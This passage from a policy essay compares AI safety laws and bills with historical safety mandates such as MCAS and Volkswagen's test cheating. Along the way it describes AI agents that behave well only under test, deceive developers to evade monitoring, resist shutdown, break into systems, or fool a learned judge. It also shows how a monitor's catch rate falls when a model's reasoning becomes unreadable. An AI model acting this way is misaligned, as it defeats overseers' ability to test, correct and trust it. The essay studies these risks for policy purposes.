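Aircraft need the kind of approval before sale that Russell admires, but certification can favour an addition to an old design over a new design. Boeing put larger engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s, and the change made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The company had the 737 MAX certified as a new version of an approved aircraft and told airlines that their pilots would not need expensive simulator training. A new aircraft would have cost much more to develop and certify.

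MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor on the outside of the plane. In the two crashes described earlier, the sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Delegation gives a regulator expertise that it cannot afford to hire, but these employees' careers depended on a company that urgently needed the aircraft approved. Boeing had also not made clear to the regulator how powerful MCAS had become during development. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, because the developers employ many of the people who best understand their systems.

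### When does a mandate produce a redesign?

Honda's engine had four advantages that a safer AI design would also need: a workable alternative already existed, officials could measure the result, the deadlines seemed real, and an outsider could comply before the leading firms did. This list comes largely from one company's experience. It is best read as a set of minimum conditions, since Honda's engine had all four advantages and still soon lost to an improved retrofit.

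Honda and Blue Plains each had an alternative near at hand. Honda's engine was based on a principle that engineers had studied for fifty years and could be built in existing factories, and Blue Plains could buy bleach. For general-purpose AI, the nearest alternative is an assistant that can build a quarter of a house in Minecraft, which is closer to the electric cars that Honda rejected than to the engine it chose. A mandate for a provably beneficial general assistant would not meet the National Research Council's definition of technology forcing, because no pilot project has shown that such an assistant is feasible. Mandates for verified gates or for preference-uncertain agents on narrow tasks would come much closer to meeting it.

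An inspector can measure a car's emissions by running it through a fixed driving cycle on rollers and weighing each pollutant. But in 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise the test and run cleanly only while it lasted. An advanced AI agent might learn to behave well only during tests, without instructions from its maker. Regulators can count how often an agent succeeds in copying itself, but they have no comparable measure of how well it serves people's real preferences. Where regulators can measure results, limiting them lets developers comply by modifying an existing design, just as carmakers could meet exhaust limits by adding catalytic converters. The closest equivalent to banning an ingredient would be a ban on certain ways of training AI or on certain kinds of agent, such as the long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues want to prohibit.

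Regulation worked better when companies believed the deadline. American carmakers learned that they could postpone a limit by fighting it, and chemical companies could reasonably expect a new administration to drop the EPA's rule. Japan was more successful because it set an interim limit that Honda's engine could meet and a fixed date for a stricter one. A government could copy this for AI by accepting good retrofits now and announcing a date for stronger evidence of safety. The date would be hard to choose. In 1970, engineers disagreed about whether cleaner cars would take three years or ten. Nobody can confidently say how long a provably beneficial assistant would take, so a company might reasonably expect the government to give way when the date arrived.

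Honda, an outsider, was able to comply and defy the rest of the industry because it had its own cars to put the engine in, a motorcycle business behind it and few existing models to change. The Californian device makers had only a component, and the carmakers managed without it. A university group with a method for making agents defer is in the same position as the device makers. To be in Honda's position, it would need its own assistant that people wanted to buy for other reasons. Building one would be hard because the leading AI companies spend far more on computing than a newcomer could easily raise.

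In one respect, though, the leading AI companies are better placed to redesign than General Motors was. GM would have had to change many different engines, but an AI company often sells many products that run on the same few models. A safer model could therefore improve all of them at once.

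## What do AI laws and bills require so far?

By early December 2026, the European Union and several American states had passed rules for the most powerful AI models, and members of Congress had proposed many more. No AI law yet worked like the exhaust limits of 1970. Most of these laws and bills are management-based, which means the developer largely decides how safe its model must be. None requires a mathematical proof of safety or favors one architecture over another, although a few provisions come close.

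In the table, "operations" are the calculations a developer performs to train a model, which lawmakers use as a rough measure of its power.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who carries the burden | What satisfies it | Gain from a safer architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | General-purpose model, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Developer | Evaluations, risk assessment, safety measures, incident reports | Lighter testing if the model closely resembles one already assessed |
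| California's SB 53 (in force) | Above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer publishes; the state must prove a violation | A safety plan that the developer follows, plus reports | None |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | Outside checks of AI systems | Verifiers and auditors | Meeting the rules for such bodies | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Illinois' SB 315 (enacted) | Large developers of frontier models | As in California | Safety plans and incident reports | None |
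| White House accord (voluntary) | A company's signature | Nobody, legally | Internal and external audits | None |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers | Developer for plans and audits; government for emergency orders | Plans and audits; for the largest firms, a verifier's view that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | None directly |
| Senate duty-of-care talks (no text) | The most advanced models | Developer, on request | Evidence of reasonable steps | Possible, if design counts as a reasonable step |
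| American AI Security Act (House bill) | Covered model before release | Developer gives access; government must finish its review in time | Following the reviewers' recommendations | None |
| AI Safety Board bill (blocked, September 2026) | New model, 45 days before release | Developer gives access | Access to the model | None known |
| Hawley–Blumenthal risk evaluation bill | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Taking part in government tests | None |
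| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models from the largest developers | Developer for plans; government must persuade a judge to halt a model | Tests, safety plans and outside reviews | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Expensive models with large sales | Developer | A working means of shutdown | Little, since either kind of system can have one |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Abilities that define superintelligence | Developer must stay outside the definition | Nothing, for a system inside it | Possible, depending on how the definition works |

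The triggers mostly depend on size. A preference-uncertain agent that handled only narrow tasks would probably fall below them, which would save its maker the cost of compliance, but any small learned system would get the same saving. The saving is also modest. If plans, audits and staff cost a large developer $100 million a year, avoiding them would offset 1 per cent of the $10 billion competitiveness gap in the earlier example.

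### Europe's code

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model.

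The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, and developers that do not sign it must show that they comply in another adequate way. Under its safety chapter, a signatory defines levels of risk by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The signatory then tests the model, estimates the risk and adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

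This last step gives the Code some force, because a signatory that found a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway would break its commitments. But the signatory writes the criteria itself and can express its estimates in words instead of numbers. The Code's examples of safety measures include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which is the closest any of these texts comes to Russell's proofs. The same list includes filters and refusal training, so a developer can comply without attempting a guarantee.

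The Code also lets a developer do less testing on a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must have no known difference in architecture, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. A developer can easily argue this for a slightly improved version of an existing model. The first preference-uncertain assistant would have no close predecessor, so its maker would probably have to do all the testing. Boeing had a similar reason to certify the 737 MAX as a version of an older aircraft.

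A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". A safer architecture could, in principle, be one of these. But the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, so the exception fits an unexpectedly weak model better than a capable one that defers to people.

### Plans that developers write for themselves

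California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for most American proposals. A large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell a state office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A developer that doesn't follow its own plan breaks the law, which makes safety promises enforceable but also gives developers a reason to promise less.

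California has since passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the outside bodies that verify or audit AI systems. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits if such a body had certified their models. That reward would have been much larger than any in SB 53, but a learned system with good safeguards could have earned the certificate as easily as one redesigned to be provably beneficial.

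New York came closer to limiting the risk itself. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, large developers will instead have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

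Illinois followed with SB 315, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as a frontier model safety bill. In Utah, a similar bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Utah bill would have required large developers that trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations to produce public safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House opposed it even though it left the choice of design entirely to the company.

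The White House accord of September 2026, which six technology executives signed with President Trump, addresses some of the same issues but has no legal force. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act's test

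The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, as Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The bill has three tiers:

- Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
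- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety plan. An independent auditor checks every year whether they have followed it.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier, who judges whether the plan and safeguards are good enough.

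The verifier's standard in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the clearest exception to the management-based pattern. The act defines risk mitigation as acceptable when it is enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a performance standard, though it sets no numerical threshold.

The standard permits more risk from models that are more useful. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A learned system worth $50 billion a year to society passes if its annual chance of causing one is below one in 200. A preference-uncertain agent worth $5 billion a year passes only if its chance is below one in 2,000. If the learned system's risk is one in 250 and the agent's is one in 1,000, the learned system passes and the agent fails, even though the agent is a quarter as likely to cause a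 catastrophe.

The result is defensible on these numbers, because the learned system yields a net benefit of $10 billion a year after subtracting the expected loss, while the agent has a net cost of $5 billion. But the test compares each model with having no model at all, so it does not favour a better alternative when one exists. Suppose a redesign worth $45 billion a year had a risk of only one in 10,000. The learned system would still pass, even though the redesign's net benefit would be $44 billion, more than four times as large. In a product liability case, by contrast, a claimant could point to the redesign as a reasonable alternative.

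A verifier might demand stronger evidence than the bill does. It can get a licence only if a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security finds its proposed tests and methods adequate. It can lose the licence if a model it has verified fails to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, and one could specialise in formal proofs. However, developers choose which licensed verifier to hire, and most would probably avoid one that insisted on proofs.

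The FRONTIER Act treats some of the behaviour that Russell wants to ban as a reason to file a report. Reportable critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Russell would remove the product from the market immediately, whereas the bill would require the government to make a further finding before restricting the model.

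### The case for stopping a model

The government's main power under the FRONTIER Act is an emergency order that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The order requires an imminent risk, defined as present or impending, that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal requires a new finding. If the developer requests a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order.

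Anthropic's draft bill uses a similar threshold but gives the government less power. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. The danger would have to be foreseeable, near-term and the result of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. The firm notes that none of the recently disclosed AI incidents caused harm on the required scale. A judge could still act on a risk before the harm occurred, but harmless escapes would be weak evidence that a disaster was near.

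Both texts put the burden of proof on the government, so a model of uncertain risk could stay on sale. A developer therefore gains little by switching from a system it cannot explain to one it can show to be safe.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the government review AI models before release. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

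This deadline protects companies from an agency that delays indefinitely, but it also lets a model reach the market because reviewers ran out of time. The risk is greatest for an unfamiliar architecture or a very complex learned system, which would take longer to examine. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days' access to models before developers share them with other trusted partners. Another bill would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days' access before release, but opponents blocked it in September.

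In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and gave the department the information it requested. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not set a result that a model must achieve. A company that submitted a dangerous model could therefore comply, although the results might persuade Congress to pass a stricter law.

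### A duty to design for safety

Senate talks could produce a rule that addresses design more directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators want developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks, and no bill text had appeared by mid-September.

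The Commerce Secretary might also be able to request "proof" that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Proof here means evidence about a company's conduct, which could include test records and a description of its safeguards. Russell wants evidence about what the system itself will do.

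A duty of care could still eventually reward redesign. Once a preference-uncertain agent could do the same work at a similar cost, a regulator might argue that choosing a riskier learned system was unreasonable. But as under negligence law, a company with a good retrofit would have little reason to invent such an agent.

### Required shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to a design mandate. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new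 model might therefore be exempt during its first year on sale.

A company that runs a model in its own data centres can usually meet such a requirement by cutting off access or power. A strict regulator could also require a switch that the agent cannot reach, such as Carey's hard-wired module. Like the shutdown rule that Russell proposed to the Senate, the bill would give a company no reason to prefer a preference-uncertain agent.

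The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill would probably not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, and this breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's duties also extend to models that developers use internally.

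### A ban defined by what a system can do

A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. Its definition of a superintelligent system matters to companies deciding how to build their next models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists three of the criteria: the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

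If the ban covered only systems that met every criterion, a developer could avoid it by building a highly capable model that could not resist shutdown. That would be the largest reward for a safer architecture in any of these proposals, because the developer would otherwise have no product. A preference-uncertain agent might be exempt if its developer could show that it would always defer, but so might a learned agent with a reliable hard-wired off switch.

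If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban would cover even an obedient system if it accelerated AI research, so the company would gain nothing by redesigning the model to accept shutdown. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that, according to Crowell & Moring, would temporarily prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to develop more capable AI. This bill, too, targets an ability that a preference-uncertain agent could have, so the maker of a safer agent would benefit only if the guardrails that ended the prohibition took its design into account.

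### How large are the penalties?

Most American proposals set fines in the millions of dollars. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers that broke the rules on plans, reports or verification could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. In the running example, a company chose the redesign only when the sanction exceeded $112.5 billion. Fines for one continuing violation would take 308 years to reach that amount, or almost 31 years at the bill's rate of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

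The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, would reach $112.5 billion only for a company with an annual turnover of $3.75 trillion, far more than any company has. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, it would be $3 billion. In the example, even the $1 billion retrofit was worth its cost only if the sanction exceeded $5 billion, so neither this fine nor a single year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act would have justified it alone. Companies also add safeguards for other reasons, such as keeping customers' trust and avoiding lawsuits.

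Losing access to the market is a stronger threat. A 90-day suspension of a product that earns $15 billion a year would cost its maker about $3.7 billion, and an EU withdrawal order could cost it much more. But a company can usually expect to return to the market sooner by adding a safeguard than by starting again with a new architecture.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump can still veto their bills. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules.

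Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte's support. Lau and colleagues relay a report that the new version would add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are weaker. Regulators would learn more about how developers use AI to build AI, but developers would still choose the architecture. Lieu, who was about to join the House Democratic leadership, wanted his shutdown bill to pass before the old Congress ended.

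In September, 20 organisations and several individual experts asked Senate leaders for independent audits and mandatory safety standards for AI models, set by the government instead of the companies. Their letter is hosted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Such standards could include a numerical limit on risk or a requirement for formal proof, but the letter leaves Congress or a regulator to choose the limit and the evidence.

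## Would mandates lock in added safeguards on learned systems?

Companies can comply with almost all of these laws and bills by adding safeguards to learned systems. Such rules might also lock in learned systems, meaning that they would persist because investment, skills and rules had grown around them, even if another technology would be better.

Mandates could lock in added safeguards because lawmakers base their rules on what leading developers already do, and standards bodies and auditors then turn those practices into checklists. Following the checklist gives a company legal protection, so companies invest in meeting it. A newcomer with a different architecture then has to pass tests written for another kind of system. Europe's rules show signs of each step, but they also contain ways to avoid lock-in, and a strict rule could make a new design more valuable.

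### How an early lead can last

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it, even if the other side would be better. Small payments to individual drivers would not change the outcome.

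Driving on the more popular side of the road is an example of increasing returns, which means that a choice becomes more beneficial as more people make it. Many technologies have this property because engineers improve them by watching people use them. Others have the opposite property, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as it spreads because the best dam sites run out.

In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time and choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Some initially prefer one technology and some the other. Suppose safety-minded customers value a preference-uncertain agent 10 points more than a learned system, and each sale adds 1 point to the value of the design sold. Once learned systems are more than 10 sales ahead, even the safety-minded customers buy them, and nobody chooses the other design again.

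An early winner can also shut out a technology that would have improved faster. Suppose all customers are alike, and a learned system is worth 10 to the first customer and gains 1 with each sale. A new design is worth 5 and would gain 3 with each sale, but everyone buys the learned system because it is worth more when they choose.

| Customers so far | Value of the learned system to the next customer | Value of the new design to the next customer | Value of the new design if everyone had chosen it |
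|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| 100 | 110 | 5 | 305 |

At the start, a government could have changed this outcome with a subsidy of just over 5 for the first customer and 2 for the second, which would have made the new design the better choice for everyone who came later. After 100 sales, it would have to pay 35 customers a total of about 1,890 to get the same result. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily reverse lock-in, and that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

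Regulatory approval can also have increasing returns. If a set of safety tests costs $200 million to develop and ten learned models share it, the cost is $20 million per model. Tests for a new design that needed its own set would cost the full $200 million. But the $180 million difference is less than 2 per cent of the $10 billion competitiveness gap in the running example. On these figures, the rules would add only slightly to the market lead that learned systems had gained before the rules existed.

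Arthur's model also assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. But a rich AI company that believed in a new design could help it compete by selling it at a loss to the first customers, hoping to recover the money later.

Some economists would not call this lock-in. A sceptical reference entry on path dependence, hosted by FindLaw, applies the term only where a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. By that test, no rule can be locking out preference-uncertain assistants today, because nobody has built a better general-purpose one. The test is useful for checking exaggerated claims, but it excludes any better design that nobody developed because investors expected it to have trouble getting approved.

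### Signs of lock-in in Europe's rules

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that "industry best practice" and the experience of AI companies informed it. When the final version came out, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

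However, hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part in writing the Code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code might harm innovation in Europe. If the Code had only described what Meta already did, the company would have had less reason to object.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives existing developers some influence over what it will require, because it defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". But many of its duties require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as research and technology beyond best practice, so a university could raise the standard without the companies' agreement. The Code also makes an exception if a company can "conclusively"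 rule out a risk with a less advanced method. A verified gate might qualify, because a simple proof about a small program can be more conclusive than a sophisticated test of a neural network.

Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, lets companies rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European body adopts at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators initially assume it has obeyed the parts of the law that the standard covers. The Code offers weaker protection because, under its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A future standard could therefore give companies a stronger reason than the Code does to build their systems around one set of tests.

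A company that uses neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". This keeps the law open to new designs, but AI, Data & Analytics Network notes that companies that sign the Code get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. The uncertainty could cost far more than the paperwork. If a product would earn $5 billion a year, a three-month delay while officials considered an unfamiliar argument would cost its maker $1.25 billion.

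### Tests written for language models

Some of the tests in the Code assume that a developer has added safety to a finished model. Under the Code, evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse requests. This makes sense for a chatbot with added safeguards, because it shows what the model could do if someone removed them. An agent that is uncertain about human preferences may have no such version, because its deference comes from the same objective that makes it useful.

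The drafters allowed for this by adding "if it exists". They also require tests that suit the particular model, and many of their examples would work for any architecture. For example, evaluators can test whether an assistant helps novices make a weapon by comparing novices with and without it. The more serious problem is that the safety of a preference-uncertain agent depends on its model of how people's actions relate to their wishes, and the Code does not specifically call for testing that model. The agent's maker could therefore pass every listed test and still have shown little about the part most likely to fail.

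The Code also favours models that were already on the market. A developer can do less testing on a model that closely resembles a "safe reference model". A model that went on the market before July 2025 can qualify as a reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The similar model then needs no independent outside evaluation, and its developer does not have to publish a summary of its safety report.

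This exemption is the clearest sign of lock-in in the Code, but its effect is limited. Apart from minor improvements, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, so a company cannot use the exemption for a much more capable system. A newcomer could also use an open-weight model as its reference. Even a preference-uncertain assistant with modest capabilities might qualify if its maker could convince the regulator that the unfamiliar design introduced no new dangers.

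Thresholds based on computing power can also penalise safety training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ on simulated conversations that teach it to find out what users want. If regulators count both, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the European threshold. A small company might skip the extra training to avoid the stricter rules.

Other provisions help newcomers. Small companies can follow simpler procedures, and a model less capable than some freely downloadable model is exempt from the Code's security duties. One of the Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, supports recognising companies that achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means that achieve greater efficiency". The efficiency requirement is unfortunate because a preference-uncertain agent that was safer but more expensive would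 not clearly meet it, and the case for using regulation to change AI design assumes that the safer product may cost more.

### How rules could help a new design

A performance standard can weaken the advantage of familiar designs because it doesn't specify an architecture. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code gives leading developers a strong incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. If regulators measure results and developers compete on them, a newcomer can use better results as a selling point.

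If retrofits kept failing to meet a legal limit, an alternative would become more valuable. In the running example, a learned system earns $15 billion and a redesign $5 billion. Suppose the law allows a company to sell either one only if it meets the limit, and the redesign is certain to pass. Ignoring the cost of safeguards, the company does better with the redesign once the learned system has less than a one in three chance of passing. At a 70 per cent chance, the learned system has an expected value of $10.5 billion, so the company keeps it. If repeated failures cut the chance to 20 per cent, the expected value falls to $3 billion, less than the redesign would earn.

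This reply to the lock-in argument depends on the government keeping the limit. If no major AI product met it, officials would face the same pressure that led Congress to postpone the exhaust limits of the 1970s. They might also reasonably conclude that the limit was too strict. An alternative that already worked would make the limit easier to keep, as Honda's engine did in Japan.

Rules can also require measurements that a new design will need. Customers have little reason to pay for an agent that accepts correction if they can't tell which agents do. The Code calls for tests of a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and it lists a model's resistance to having its goals changed as one possible source of risk. Suppose a standard test includes 3,000 attempts to stop an agent, and a learned system resists 30 of them. If a preference-uncertain agent resists none, its maker can claim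 with 95 per cent confidence that it would resist fewer than 0.1 per cent of such attempts, compared with about 1 per cent for its rival. A small company could not easily persuade its larger competitors to take that test, but a regulator could require it.

The benefit depends on which tests regulators choose. If the tests measured only whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a newcomer whose system's main advantage was accepting correction would have no official result showing customers that advantage.

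### Are safeguards on learned systems good enough?

If retrofits keep people safe, locking them in would do little harm. The best evidence that they do is that they sometimes work much better than human supervision. In the Anthropic study described earlier, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. OpenAI's internal tests also gave it enough warning to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. A verified gate offers even stronger protection against a specific danger.

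However, the models underneath the safeguards still misbehave, as the disguised login credential and the break-ins of 2026 showed. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet fully rely on its models. It has also proposed making reliable monitoring a condition for building more powerful models, which suggests that some developers don't have reliable monitoring yet.

Monitoring often relies on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. The Code lists this text becoming harder for people to read as an example of a change developers should report. It also warns that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

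A regulator could approve an agent because of a safeguard that is much weaker in a later version. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of forbidden actions when the agent's reasoning is readable, but only 60 per cent when it is not. If the reasoning is readable in 95 per cent of cases, the monitor misses about 3 per cent of forbidden actions. If a later version's reasoning is readable in only half of cases, the monitor misses about 20 per cent.

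On this evidence, retrofits look good enough for many ordinary mistakes, especially where a gate can limit the damage, but much less secure against capable agents that try to get round them. The World Economic Forum article that Russell co-wrote warns that reducing harmful tendencies after a system is built may not be enough for more autonomous AI. But it proposes replacing simple filters with system-wide monitoring and rigorous testing, both of which a company can add to a learned system. Even a rule that followed the article closely could therefore strengthen retrofits.

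### Training a chatbot as an assistance game

Developers may be able to adopt Russell's approach while keeping their learned systems. Russell counts RLHF as a special case of an assistance game. It fits the general model if the person can only rate answers and the assistant learns from those ratings before it starts work. In a fuller version, the person and the assistant would keep interacting while the assistant worked out what she wanted.

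Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could do this with an existing language model. They propose it as future work and have not tested it. In the game, the person and the assistant act by taking turns sending messages until the person ends the conversation, and the state is everything they have written so far.

Before each conversation, the developer picks a task from a large collection of written descriptions. This task takes the place of θ, the person's hidden preferences. A second language model plays the person and sees the description, but the assistant does not. After the conversation, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. Training then rewards the assistant for successful conversations.

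Suppose the simulated person asks for a plan for her mother's birthday dinner. The full description includes twelve guests, one with a nut allergy, and a budget of £400. An assistant that immediately writes a plan might satisfy all three requirements 20 per cent of the time. If it first asks about the guests and the budget, it might succeed 80 per cent of the time. Even if the extra exchange reduces the value of success by 5 per cent, asking is worth 0.76, compared with 0.2 for answering at once, so training encourages the assistant to ask.

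Under ordinary RLHF, a human rater may reward an answer that sounds right but isn't. In the proposed game, fooling the simulated person would not help the assistant if the judge could see that the task was unfinished. For a programming assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass. The simulated person would not see all the tests, so the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that she would never notice.

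But the judge is also a learned model, and the assistant might learn to fool it. Suppose an honest assistant completes 80 per cent of its tasks, while another produces polished but wrong work that the judge accepts 85 per cent of the time. Training would favour the dishonest assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that an equally powerful judge would reduce the incentive to deceive.

The simulated people are another weakness. AssistanceZero showed that an assistant can depend heavily on the model of human behaviour it trains with. A language model that has just read a clear task description may express preferences more consistently than a tired customer who hasn't decided what she wants. The collection of tasks also limits what the assistant learns to take into account. If no description mentions the neighbours, an assistant could plan a very noisy party without losing any reward.

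This training would not produce a proof of benefit, because the off-switch theorem assumes an agent that reasons correctly about its uncertainty. The developer would have a large neural network that had learned to act as though it were uncertain in its training conversations. The network might not meet the earlier definition of a preference-uncertain design. AssistanceZero has a separate output that estimates the person's goal, but the proposal for language models doesn't include one. A developer could add one, which would let inspectors check whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

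The approach redesigns the assistant's objective but retrofits it to an existing learned system, which makes it much easier to adopt than a new architecture. The developer can keep its data centres, its engineers and most of its product's abilities. It can also reuse most existing safety tests, because the result is still a language model. A regulator could encourage this training by measuring whether assistants ask for missing information, admit unfinished work and stop when told to.

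Such a regulator would promote part of Russell's idea without the part he considers most important. Customers would probably get better assistants, and some incentives for deception would weaken. But the company still could not explain why its model behaved well, so it could offer little more assurance against rare disasters than it can now.

### Drafting rules that leave room for new designs

Legislators can reduce lock-in by setting targets for results and tightening them on a published schedule. For example, a law might allow an agent to cross a red line once in 100,000 tasks at first, once in a million tasks two years later, and once in 10 million two years after that. Companies would know that today's safeguards might not meet later targets and could begin work on alternatives early.

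The weakness of this approach is measurement. By the 3/n rule, the number of test tasks a company needed would rise from 300,000 to 30 million, and its agent might still recognise the tests. The schedule would also cover only behaviour that regulators can count, so companies could improve those results while neglecting qualities that are harder to measure, such as whether an assistant understands what a person wants.

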